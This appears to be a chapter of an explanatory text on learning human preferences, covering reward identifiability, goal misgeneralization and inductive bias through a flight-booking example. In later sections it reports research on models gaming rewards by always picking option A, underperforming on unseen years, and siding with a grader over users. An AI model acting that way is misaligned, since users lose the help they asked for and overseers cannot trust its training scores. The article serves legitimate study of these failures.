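The three choices in her record all belong in the top row, so the odds stay at five to three in favour of stops. The fourth trip is a distinguishing case. If she takes the nonstop evening flight, the program multiplies the odds by *e*²/(*e*² + 1) divided by 1/(*e*² + 1), which is *e*², or about 7.4, and the odds rise to about 12 to 1.

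How far the odds move depends on β, which the designer often just assumes. The same choice would multiply the odds by 1.6 if the scaled difference were 0.5, and by 148 if it were 5.

Noise in Ana's choices can help show how strong her preferences are. If she always took the better flight, her choices would show which of two flights she prefers but not by how much. Under the noisy-choice model, how often she slips shows the size of the difference. Suppose she takes the nonstop morning flight 88% of the time over hundreds of trips. With *a* points for a nonstop flight and *b* for a morning one, this shows that β(*a* + *b*) is about 2. It still doesn't show *a* − *b*, which decides the fourth trip. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons can therefore identify a reward function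 more precisely than perfect ones, but they warn that the benefit depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Human errors are often systematic. Suppose a website always lists the nonstop flight first, and Ana, booking late at night, clicks the first result. A program that uses the noisy-choice model treats each click as further evidence that she dislikes stops, so more clicks make it more confident but no more accurate.

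People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines this case under the weak assumption that the person's average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero over time. Their behaviour then reveals the best action in each situation, but generally not how they rank the others. Assuming noisy choice restores guarantees about the whole reward function, but a person would fit the noisy-choice formula exactly only if they estimated the value of every option perfectly.

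Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong a choice model can be before the inference fails. They count the inference as successful if the learned reward function is guaranteed to rank all courses of action in the same order as the true one. By this standard, the noisy-choice model can have the wrong value of β, which only stretches or shrinks the scores, but no other error. The model in which people always choose the best option can have no error at all, except in trivial cases. Allowing small errors in the reward function doesn't solve the problem, because behaviour that differs only slightly from what these models predict can still lead to a large error.

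These are worst-case results, so they don't show that ordinary human mistakes usually lead to badly wrong reward functions. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong choice models caused large errors, but these shrank as the models improved.

### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

Even with a correct choice model and unlimited data, several reward functions can fit equally well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour in a setting where each action leads to a new state, such as an airport or a seat on a plane.

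When rewards depend only on the state, the reward for the present state is the same whatever the person does next, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. Behaviour is then optimal if, in every state, the chosen action leads to next states that are worth at least as much on average as those any other action would lead to. A reward function that gives every state zero reward always meets this condition, because it makes all states worth the same.

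To exclude such solutions, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This wouldn't help with Ana's fourth trip, because if *a* and *b* can each be at most 1, the flight she took three times has its largest lead when both equal 1, and the two flights on the fourth trip then tie.

Another kind of ambiguity comes from moving points between the steps of a journey. Suppose one reward function takes away one point when Ana lands at a hub to change planes. A second gives her four points for landing there and takes away five when she leaves. Both give the journey a total of −1, so both explain the same choices, but only the second describes a traveller who enjoys being at the hub.

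This is an example of potential shaping, which replaces the reward *R* for a move from state *s* to state *s*′ with

*R*(*s*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The potential Φ can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of the journey, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. In the example, γ is 1 and the hub has a potential of 5. Over a whole journey, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting point, which is the same for every route, so potential shaping never changes which route is best.

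Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. They prove that noisy choices determine the reward function except for potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Perfect choices leave more reward functions possible. But in all these cases, a program that only needs to find the best behaviour in the environment where it collected its data can use any reward function that fits the data.

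The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose a nonstop flight scores zero and a one-stop flight carries a 10% risk of a missed connection. Ana's choices between them depend on the average score of the one-stop flight, so a program could learn the wrong scores for its two outcomes:

| | Makes the connection | Misses it | Average at 10% risk | Average at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
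| Ana's true scores | −1 | −10 | −1.9 | −5.5 |
| Learned scores | −3 | +8 | −1.9 | +2.5 |

Both rows fit everything she does while the risk stays at 10%. If a strike raises it to 50%, the program will start sending her through the hub, as though she enjoyed being stranded. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's consequences have changed, its learned average score can take any value. The result holds only if the reward function can give different scores to different outcomes of the same action, as this one does.

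Potential shaping is still harmless when the consequences of actions change, but not when the discount factor does. If a program counts the second leg of the journey at half weight, the reward function that gives 4 points for landing and −5 for leaving scores the one-stop flight at 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 points, higher than the nonstop flight.

Observing the same person under different conditions can resolve this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that noisy choices are enough if they are made under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. If the program also had enough data on Ana's choices during a strike, it would have two averages and could calculate the two unknown scores from them.

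### Splitting behaviour into preferences and mistakes

Observing people in more environments can't remove the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the choice model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a learner could infer both a person's preferences and their mistakes from behaviour alone. They call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner, which includes all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness.

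Suppose Ana chooses nonstop flights when she books during the day, but chooses whichever flight is first on the list when she books late at night. Here are four ways to split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner.

| Split | Reward function | Planner | What a helpful program would book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgement | She wants few stops | Chooses well by day and carelessly at night | A nonstop flight |
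| Fully rational | She wants exactly what she takes, day or night | Always takes the best option | Whatever she would take |
| Anti-rational | She wants to avoid exactly what she takes | Always takes the worst option | Anything she would not take |
| Zero reward | She wants nothing | Produces her behaviour whatever she wants | Any flight |

All four fit her behaviour perfectly. The argument that a preference for simplicity doesn't select the right one goes as follows:

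1. The learner observes only behaviour. To be generous, suppose it knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation.
2. This behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner, neither of which the learner can observe.
3. For any reward function whatever, some planner fits. The learner can always choose one that produces the observed behaviour and ignores the reward function.
4. So behaviour alone rules out no reward function.
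5. Suppose the learner therefore prefers the pair with the shortest description, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.
6. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
7. The fully rational, anti-rational and zero-reward pairs each need only a few lines of program beyond a description of the behaviour. They are therefore close to the shortest possible.
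8. The correct pair also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are, so it is probably longer.
9. A preference for short descriptions therefore doesn't select the correct pair.

Steps 3 and 4 need almost no proof. Steps 6 and 7 hold for any programming language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as "take the option with the highest score". Step 8 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples that show how detailed a description of human error would need to be. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such differences as errors, without the reward function including them.

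One part of the result doesn't depend on this conjecture. Given the correct pair, a learner can flip the sign of every score in the reward function and make the planner aim for low scores instead of high ones. The behaviour stays the same, and the length of the description barely changes. In the noisy-choice formula, replacing β with −β and *u* with −*u* leaves every probability unchanged, because β*u* = (−β)(−*u*). Choices can therefore never show that β is positive, and the designer has to assume it.

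One could object that even a slight difference in length matters a great deal to a learner that halves the prior probability of a pair for every extra bit of program. Ten bits would give odds of about 1,000 to 1, so such a learner might firmly reject the reversed pair. But the programming language determines which of the two is shorter, so a designer who picks a language because it favours the right answer has supplied the assumption themselves. An advantage of a few bits over the reversed pair also wouldn't be enough if the correct pair needs hundreds more bits than the zero-reward pair, as step 8 suggests.

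Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the zero-reward pair remains among the simplest if the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three extreme pairs, but a learner could still treat Ana as fully rational in half of all situations and as wanting nothing in the other half.

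If no reward function is ruled out, then whatever a program does for Ana, there is a reward function under which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Records of other travellers can show how people's behaviour varies, but they don't reduce this risk, because each record can be split into wants and mistakes in the same ways as Ana's.

### What people assume about each other's mistakes

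People nevertheless infer each other's preferences every day, and they often agree. A friend who heard that Ana had booked a stop at one in the morning would probably say that she was tired, not that she wants stops at night. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, since their argument applies to human learners too, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as approximately rational. Two plausible candidates are "people usually get easy choices right" and "tiredness causes mistakes".

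This is a good reply to the conclusion that nobody can know what anyone else wants, but it doesn't refute the theorem. A learner could succeed with the right normative assumptions if someone can state them or otherwise build them in.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried a practical version. They used a language model to estimate the probability *D* that a cognitive bias had affected each human choice between two answers, and then set

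β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *D*)))

The constant θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before it loses much of its weight, and *k* sets how sharply the weight falls. A choice that probably reflects a bias gets a β close to zero and has little influence on the learned reward function. In tests on simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four, models trained with this adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it.

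The method worked on questions where the researchers had a standard for correct answers. In one well-known problem, people read a description of a politically active woman called Linda, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. There is no such standard for whether Ana should care more about stops or mornings. A language model that called one of her choices biased would be relying on a view about how sensible travellers choose.

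Horter and colleagues found that, even with a clear standard, their detector could systematically get the direction of a bias wrong, mistaking the biased answer for the unbiased one. They used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to decide when to reverse the detector's output. This is a small-scale case of the ambiguity between a reward function and its opposite, and people's labels resolved it.

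People don't always agree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions may be enough for a program to rule out that Ana wants whatever she avoids, but they are less likely to settle whether she made a mistake when she paid $200 to avoid a one-hour stop.

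### Looking beyond behaviour

A different reply is that learners can have better evidence than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding.

A card player who calls Bob's bet may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that his hand is probably weaker than hers. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. The reward functions for these two goals are exact opposites in this situation, yet both explain her call.

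If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, while another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. We could tell from the code what she wants, even though both versions take the same action.

The theorem doesn't cover this evidence because step 1 limits the learner to behaviour. But the reader of the code has to know that the label "chance of winning" is accurate. If the quantity were actually the chance of losing, the same code would show the opposite preference. Programmers usually choose helpful labels, but a human brain has none, so a scientist would first have to work out what its internal states represent. If Alice were human, it would be easier to watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this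 would usually settle the question in practice, but only because people already make so many normative assumptions about each other's behaviour.

Ana could also tell the program that she hates changing planes. Her statement can distinguish a preference about stops from one about mornings when her bookings can't. But speaking is also behaviour, so the program has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

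## Goal misgeneralization

The learners described so far work from assumptions that somebody wrote down, such as a determination rule, a prior or a choice model. Most AI systems learn differently. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and adjusts the numbers in a neural network, often millions of them, to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Nobody lists the hypotheses or gives them probabilities. The network still has an inductive bias, because it will do something definite in situations that its rewards left open, but its designers may not find out what that bias is until such a situation arises.

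### The agents that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent, the program that learns to act, runs and jumps from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they ran to the end of the level and often ignored the coin, even though only the coin had ever earned them a reward.

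Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea from reinforcement learning to learned systems in general. A system misgeneralizes its goal when four things are true:

1. The feedback was correct in every training case.
2. In some new situation, the system still has the skills that the intended goal requires.
3. Its behaviour there does not serve the intended goal.
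4. Its behaviour does competently serve some other goal.

If the designers of CoinRun had rewarded agents for reaching the end of the level, the first condition would fail. Agents that ran past the coin would be doing what they were rewarded for, and the designers could fix this by correcting the reward. If the agents had started falling into pits as soon as the coin moved, the second would fail, because the problem would be the agents' lack of skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) traces the distinction between failures of skill and goal misgeneralization to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 called a failure benign if the agent merely stops being capable and malign if it capably pursues something else.

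The definition concerns only behaviour, so it does not distinguish an agent that runs to the end of the level because it somehow represents the end as its target from one that just has a strong habit of moving right.

### A rule that is true only in training

Let *x* be one attempt at a CoinRun level. The attempts can go as follows.

| Attempt | Reached the coin | Reached the end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
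| Coin at the end; the agent gets there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coin at the end; the agent falls into a pit | No | No | No |
| Coin halfway; the agent takes it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coin halfway; the agent jumps over it and runs to the end | No | Yes | No |

Training contains only the first two rows, where "reached the coin" and "reached the end" each determine the reward. Over all four rows, only "reached the coin" determines it, because the first and last attempts both reach the end but only one earns a reward.

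A determination rule therefore needs a range, a set *D* of cases over which it holds:

for all *x*, *y* in *D*: *F*(*x*) = *F*(*y*) → *G*(*x*) = *G*(*y*)

A rule that holds over *D* also holds over every part of *D*, but it may fail over a larger range. Narrowing the range can therefore add features that determine the reward, but it can never remove one. The feature the designers care about always determines the reward in training, but so do others that don't determine it elsewhere. More levels from the same range won't separate that feature from the others, just as a hundred more of the same choices by Ana would not have separated stops from mornings.

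Davies and Russell's rule about coaches includes the condition "for student athletes", so a reader knows not to apply it to the chess club. Nobody writes such a condition into a trained network, which will apply what it has learned to any input it receives.

### Mazes with one object

We can't predict from CoinRun alone which of several determinants a network will pick up. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied this question in mazes where they could vary one thing at a time. Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid containing a single object, and the agent saw the maze as a picture. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. The object looked the same in every maze, so if it was a red cross, "go to the red thing" and "go to the cross" earned exactly the same reward.

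Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible combinations of three colours and four shapes, for 3 million steps each. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a second object, which was red or black and had one of the four shapes. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two.

Tests of what the agents had learned recorded which of two objects each agent reached first in a maze, with 100 mazes per pair of objects. The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs.

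None of these agents had ever had to choose between two objects, so they might have wandered about or chosen inconsistently. To check this, Brown and Young used the noisy-choice formula to fit a score for each object to three-quarters of an agent's pairs, then predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in an average of 89.7% of the held-out pairs. That average covers 298 agents, including 190 additional ones trained to study the effect of a second, unrewarded object in the training mazes. This is good evidence that these agents can accurately be described as having preferences, even though training never rewarded them for choosing consistently.

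Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds, so the bias was towards particular features that the network picked up easily. Crosses had the most influence. Black had the least, probably because the walls were black too. The networks started with random weights, so they had no earlier experience to learn this bias from, unlike the children who learned to favour shape from being taught names. Brown and Young connect the bias with the type of network they used, which other researchers had found to favour shape over colour when sorting pictures.

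After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of their first object, even those the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more than they would have after the second stage alone, and valued the second object's other feature much less. Within each group of twelve agents, only the first stage of training differed, and the agents developed different preferences.

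### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network, which has 4.8 million adjustable numbers, with just ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. It predicts an agent's preferences by simulating how training would change these numbers.

Suppose first that all features are equally easy to learn. An object's value *v* is the sum of the numbers for its colour and its shape, and the agent reaches a lone object with probability

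*P* = exp(*v*) / (1 + exp(*v*))

Simulated training pushes *P* up, but a term weighted by a constant τ discourages it from becoming certain, which allows for agents that don't always succeed. The rate at which a training step changes each of the object's two numbers is

(1 − τ*v*) *P*(1 − *P*)

and features that the object lacks don't change at all. The changes stop when *v* reaches 1/τ. Each stage of training therefore works out how far the object's value falls short of 1/τ, divides the shortfall equally between the object's two features, and hands the result to the next stage.

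When the target value is 2 and all the numbers start at zero, this gives the following results for three agents with the same last stage of training.

| First stage | Last stage | Value of "red" | Value of "cross" | Choice between a red diamond and a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Red cross | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Red ring | Red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | Red diamond |
| Blue cross | Red cross | 0.5 | 1.5 | Black cross |

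All three value a red cross at 2, so nobody could tell them apart by their performance in the last stage. In the second row, the first stage had already brought "red" to 1, half of the target. The other half was split between "red" and "cross", so "cross" got 0.5 instead of 1. Psychologists call this blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light will learn little about a tone that later comes on with the light. The agent in the second row still values rings at 1, because nothing in the last stage changed that number.

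What a booking program learned this way would also depend on its earlier training. If its designers had first trained it to book nonstop evening flights for another customer and then trained it on Ana's nonstop morning flights, it would value "nonstop" at 1.5 and "morning" at 0.5, and it would book the nonstop evening flight for her fourth trip. If the earlier customer had wanted one-stop morning flights, it would book the one-stop morning flight. In both cases, the program would have fitted the same three choices by Ana perfectly.

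The full model adds a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. With it, some features can absorb more of the shortfall than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted this table and two other constants, 57 numbers in all, to their data. On the resulting scale, crosses have a strength of 8.9, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6. This matches the two agents described above, since a cross outweighs red and red outweighs a diamond.

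The model's error measured how far its predicted probabilities for each test (first object, second object or neither) were from what the agents did, with zero meaning a perfect prediction.

| Method of prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Give every outcome the same probability | 0.368 |
| Use only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
| Use both stages but ignore their order | 0.153 |
| Use both stages in order | 0.151 |
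| Fit the value of each feature to each agent's own choices | 0.125 |

The last row shows the lowest error possible for any model that adds up the values of separate features, and is not a prediction from training. The error in the fourth row is quite close to this minimum. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the two-stage agents fairly well, with an error of 0.185.

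Ignoring the first stage of training makes the predictions much worse, which is strong evidence that earlier training matters. The evidence that the order of training matters is weaker. Brown and Young found pairs of agents whose preferences changed considerably when they swapped the two stages, but knowing the order hardly improves the predictions overall.

These results come from one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent, so a difference between two agents could be luck. Patterns across many agents are more reliable. Language models are also trained in several stages, starting with pretraining on huge amounts of text, and Brown and Young hope, but have not yet shown, that their approach will extend to these models.

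### Training on the worst cases

If confounded training data cause the failure, designers could look for cases where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behavior, and train on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when this approach is guaranteed to succeed. In their example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The intended goal is to go to the cheese, and the unintended one is to go to the corner.

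Standard training aims for the highest average reward, and in practice it stops somewhere short of the maximum. Let each maze be worth between 0 and 1, and suppose training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible. Suppose also that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. Then:

1. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the full reward in 99% of the mazes.
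2. In the remaining 1%, it loses at most 1 per maze.
3. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.01, so training may stop with this mouse.
4. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes it meets later, and going to the corner costs it more than 0.5 in each of them, its average loss is then above 0.45.

In general, the failure is possible whenever the share of distinguishing cases in training is no greater than the error training tolerates. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a mouse. Whether it does depends on the network's inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out of their model.

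Their alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the highest reward possible in a maze and the reward the mouse gets. A second program, the adversary, searches for the mazes in which the mouse's regret is highest, and the mouse trains on those. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can produce high regret by moving the cheese out of the corner. A mouse that behaves perfectly in every maze would have no regret, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. This guarantees that a mouse whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 in every maze, and therefore on any mixture of mazes it meets later.

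An adversary that chose mazes for low reward instead of high regret might not help. It could pick mazes where even the best mouse gets almost nothing, and the corner-seeking mouse would learn little from them.

In experiments with small simulated worlds, agents trained on a fixed random selection of levels misgeneralized. Agents trained with existing regret-based methods did so less often, and the more advanced of these methods worked better. None fully achieved the theorem's guarantee, because a real adversary doesn't always find the worst case.

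Abdel Sadek and colleagues make two assumptions that matter a great deal for learning preferences. One is that the designers can train on distinguishing cases once the adversary has found them. Someone has to be able to create these cases, for example by moving the cheese, but the designers don't have to recognize them in advance or know what the unintended goal is. Creating them is easy in a simulator, and a booking company can also invent a choice between a nonstop evening flight and a one-stop morning flight.

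The other assumption is that the reward is correct in those cases. A designer can easily write a rule that rewards the mouse for reaching the cheese, wherever it is. But the correct reward for booking Ana the nonstop evening flight depends on whether she cares more about stops or mornings, which the program was supposed to learn. Without that reward, the adversary cannot calculate the program's regret. The company could still use the method to choose which pair of flights to ask her about, and her answer would supply the missing reward.

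### Always answer A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) deliberately produced goal misgeneralization in language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They then used reinforcement learning to train small open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on these questions. Every reward was correct, and a model could earn full reward either by solving the problems or by always picking A.

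On new questions with the options shuffled, Llama 3.1 8B picked A 94% of the time and got 31% right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Without the confound, it picked A 26% of the time and got 82% right. Several other models changed just as much, but the larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy after the same training. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is larger than one of those Qwen models.

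Low accuracy could also mean that training had damaged the models' ability to do maths, so Mishra and colleagues checked the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. According to a language model acting as judge, Qwen2.5 3B reasoned its way to the correct answer and then selected a wrong option on 66% of the questions, compared with 6% after training with shuffled options. The 66% figure fell to 19% under a cruder check that only looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning. Even the lower figure shows that the model often still had the skill but used it for something other than choosing the correct answer, as the definition requires. For the smallest models, which weren't good at the problems to begin with, the evidence can't distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill.

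The habit also spread beyond maths. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other subjects, Qwen2.5 1.5B picked A 77% of the time, up from 27%. Mishra and colleagues then gave it a choice between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. They tested only one prompt, but moving the text reversed the model's choice, so the result reflects the option's position and isn't evidence that the model prefers harm.

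Further training with shuffled options repaired some models but not others. Two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B runs still picked A on about 84% of the general questions afterwards. As in the mazes, what a model learned in an earlier stage could survive later training that didn't support it, but here the later training also penalized picking A on most questions.

### Choosing between policies the model already has

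The maths models could already solve many of the problems before training began, and training made them do something else. One explanation is that reinforcement learning often selects among behaviours that a model already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which they could watch this happen. A policy is a rule for how to respond to each input. They trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters, each with its own policy:

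- Alice correctly answers questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B".
- Bob does the reverse.

The questions were the same under both labels. After the imitation stage, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, and it got 40% of the questions right under either label. Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions with label A only. The model then answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose to 63% under label A, about what the original model had scored, and fell to zero under label B. Rewarding correct answers under label B instead had the opposite effect.

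A model that refuses isn't obviously pursuing a goal, but the same pattern appeared in a variant that fits the definition better. In that variant, the unhelpful character answers with the letter after the correct one, which it can do reliably only by working out the correct answer first.

Another version resembles Goodman's "grue". Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and built a model that stayed unhelpful on questions from years it had not yet trained on. Training on 2025 questions improved its answers for 2025, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 questions fixed its answers for 2026 but not 2027. If developers tried to correct such a model by continually training it on the latest tasks, it would still underperform on the next year's.

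They explain the selection with a short calculation. Let *w*ᵢ be the probability that the model uses policy *i*, *r*ᵢ the average reward of that policy in training, and *R* the average reward of the whole mixture. Each probability depends on an adjustable score, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Training changes the score of policy *i* at the rate

*w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R*)

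Policies that earn less reward than the best one eventually disappear, whatever they would have done in other situations. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one the model already uses more often gains faster, because its *w*ᵢ is larger.

This differs from Bayes' rule, under which Ana's three choices left the odds between stops and mornings at five to three. Suppose a network instead follows policies for stops, mornings and evenings with the same starting probabilities, 50%, 30% and 20%, and receives a reward of 1 whenever it picks the flight she took. By the time the evening policy has fallen to 1%, the odds between stops and mornings have grown to nearly four to one, even though nothing in her choices favoured stops over mornings. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares how training selects among patterns of thought with Bayesian updating, because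 starting probabilities affect the result of both. The comparison is useful, but under these dynamics training can also exaggerate differences in the starting probabilities when the evidence is neutral.

Barzdukas and colleagues say that their construction is deliberately simple and may not look much like natural failures. They put the labels and the refusals into the model themselves. The experiment proves that training can improve a model on one set of questions while ruining its answers to identical questions with a different label, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

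### Does varied training solve the problem?

Narrow training largely explains the unintended goals described so far. These goals stop earning full reward if the coin moves around, the answers come in random order and the flights come in every combination. In the control condition of the maths experiment, models trained on the same questions with shuffled options usually answered by solving the problem. The minimax regret guarantee covers every unintended goal that some available case can expose.

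Varied training can also help good behaviour generalize. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on realistic scenarios from several fields, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, and it improved on a broad range of other safety tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B. They got much weaker results with other models and attributed this to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

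More varied training cases cannot remove one unintended goal, which is to do whatever earns reward. This goal fits every training set perfectly, because pursuing it always means taking the rewarded action. When the reward is correct, the intended behaviour earns it, so the two goals lead to different behaviour only when the reward is wrong. Training on those cases would favour reward-seeking.

Suppose a booking program earns a reward when a traveller confirms a flight. In training, thousands of travellers confirm only flights that suit them, so the program earns the same reward whether its goal is to find suitable flights or to get confirmations. After training, it serves Ana, who is booking late at night and confirms whichever flight is listed first. A program that seeks confirmations can list any flight first and still earn the reward, and training on more travellers like her would only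 reinforce this behavior.

More varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more variety, with a fixed amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start.

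As a simplified example, suppose training lasts 1,000 steps, and each step in which a strategy succeeds multiplies its weight by 1.01. A general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of a specialized one.

- **One environment.** Both strategies succeed at every step, so the general one still has a thousandth of the other's weight at the end.
- **Ten environments, each with its own specialized strategy.** The general strategy succeeds 1,000 times and its weight grows about 21,000-fold. Each specialized strategy succeeds only in its own 100 steps and grows 2.7-fold. The general strategy ends up with nearly eight times the weight of any specialized one.

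This leaves out that a network will seldom try an unlikely strategy, so such a strategy will grow slowly at first. The argument also applies to every general strategy, including "work out what the person wants and do it", so Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction is compatible with varied training producing the intended goal. Which general strategy becomes dominant would depend on how likely each was at the start, how quickly it improves with practice, and how often the reward is wrong in ways that a reward-seeker can exploit.

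The direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. One course project on a different model is weak evidence against the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable answers doesn't always produce reward-seekers. A new model's training scores would be the same whether or not it seeks reward, so developers have to test the finished model in situations where pleasing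 the grader differs from doing what users or developers want.

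## Assumptions language models bring from pretraining

A language model acquires much of its inductive bias before anyone trains it for a particular task. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. If a travel company fine-tuned such a model on Ana's three bookings, the examples would not show whether she avoids stops or likes mornings. But the model would already have learned from many pages in which people complain about layovers, and that could determine which flight it books for her fourth trip.

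A pretrained model's expectations act as a prior that nobody chose and nobody can read directly from the billions of numbers in its network. When a designer writes a prior by hand, giving 50% to "Ana avoids stops" and 30% to "Ana wants mornings", anyone can read those numbers and change them. The model's expectations also cover hypotheses that no designer would think to list. For example, three nonstop morning flights might suggest that Ana is a business traveller, so fine-tuning on them could also change which hotels the model recommends.

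### A prior hidden in the weights

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) explains how pretraining affects later learning in a very simple network, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Each weight is a product of numbers in two layers. Before fine-tuning, the researchers reset the network so that it outputs zero for every input. Pretraining still affects what the network learns next, because the first layer keeps larger numbers for features that were useful in pretraining.

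Suppose fine-tuning on Ana's record requires the nonstop morning flight to score one point more than the one-stop evening flight, so that *a* + *b* = 1. Any division of the point between "nonstop" and "morning" fits. The theorem implies that training divides it in proportion to a quantity *r*, which for each feature is

*r* = 2*c*(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (*w*/*c*)²)) + γ²

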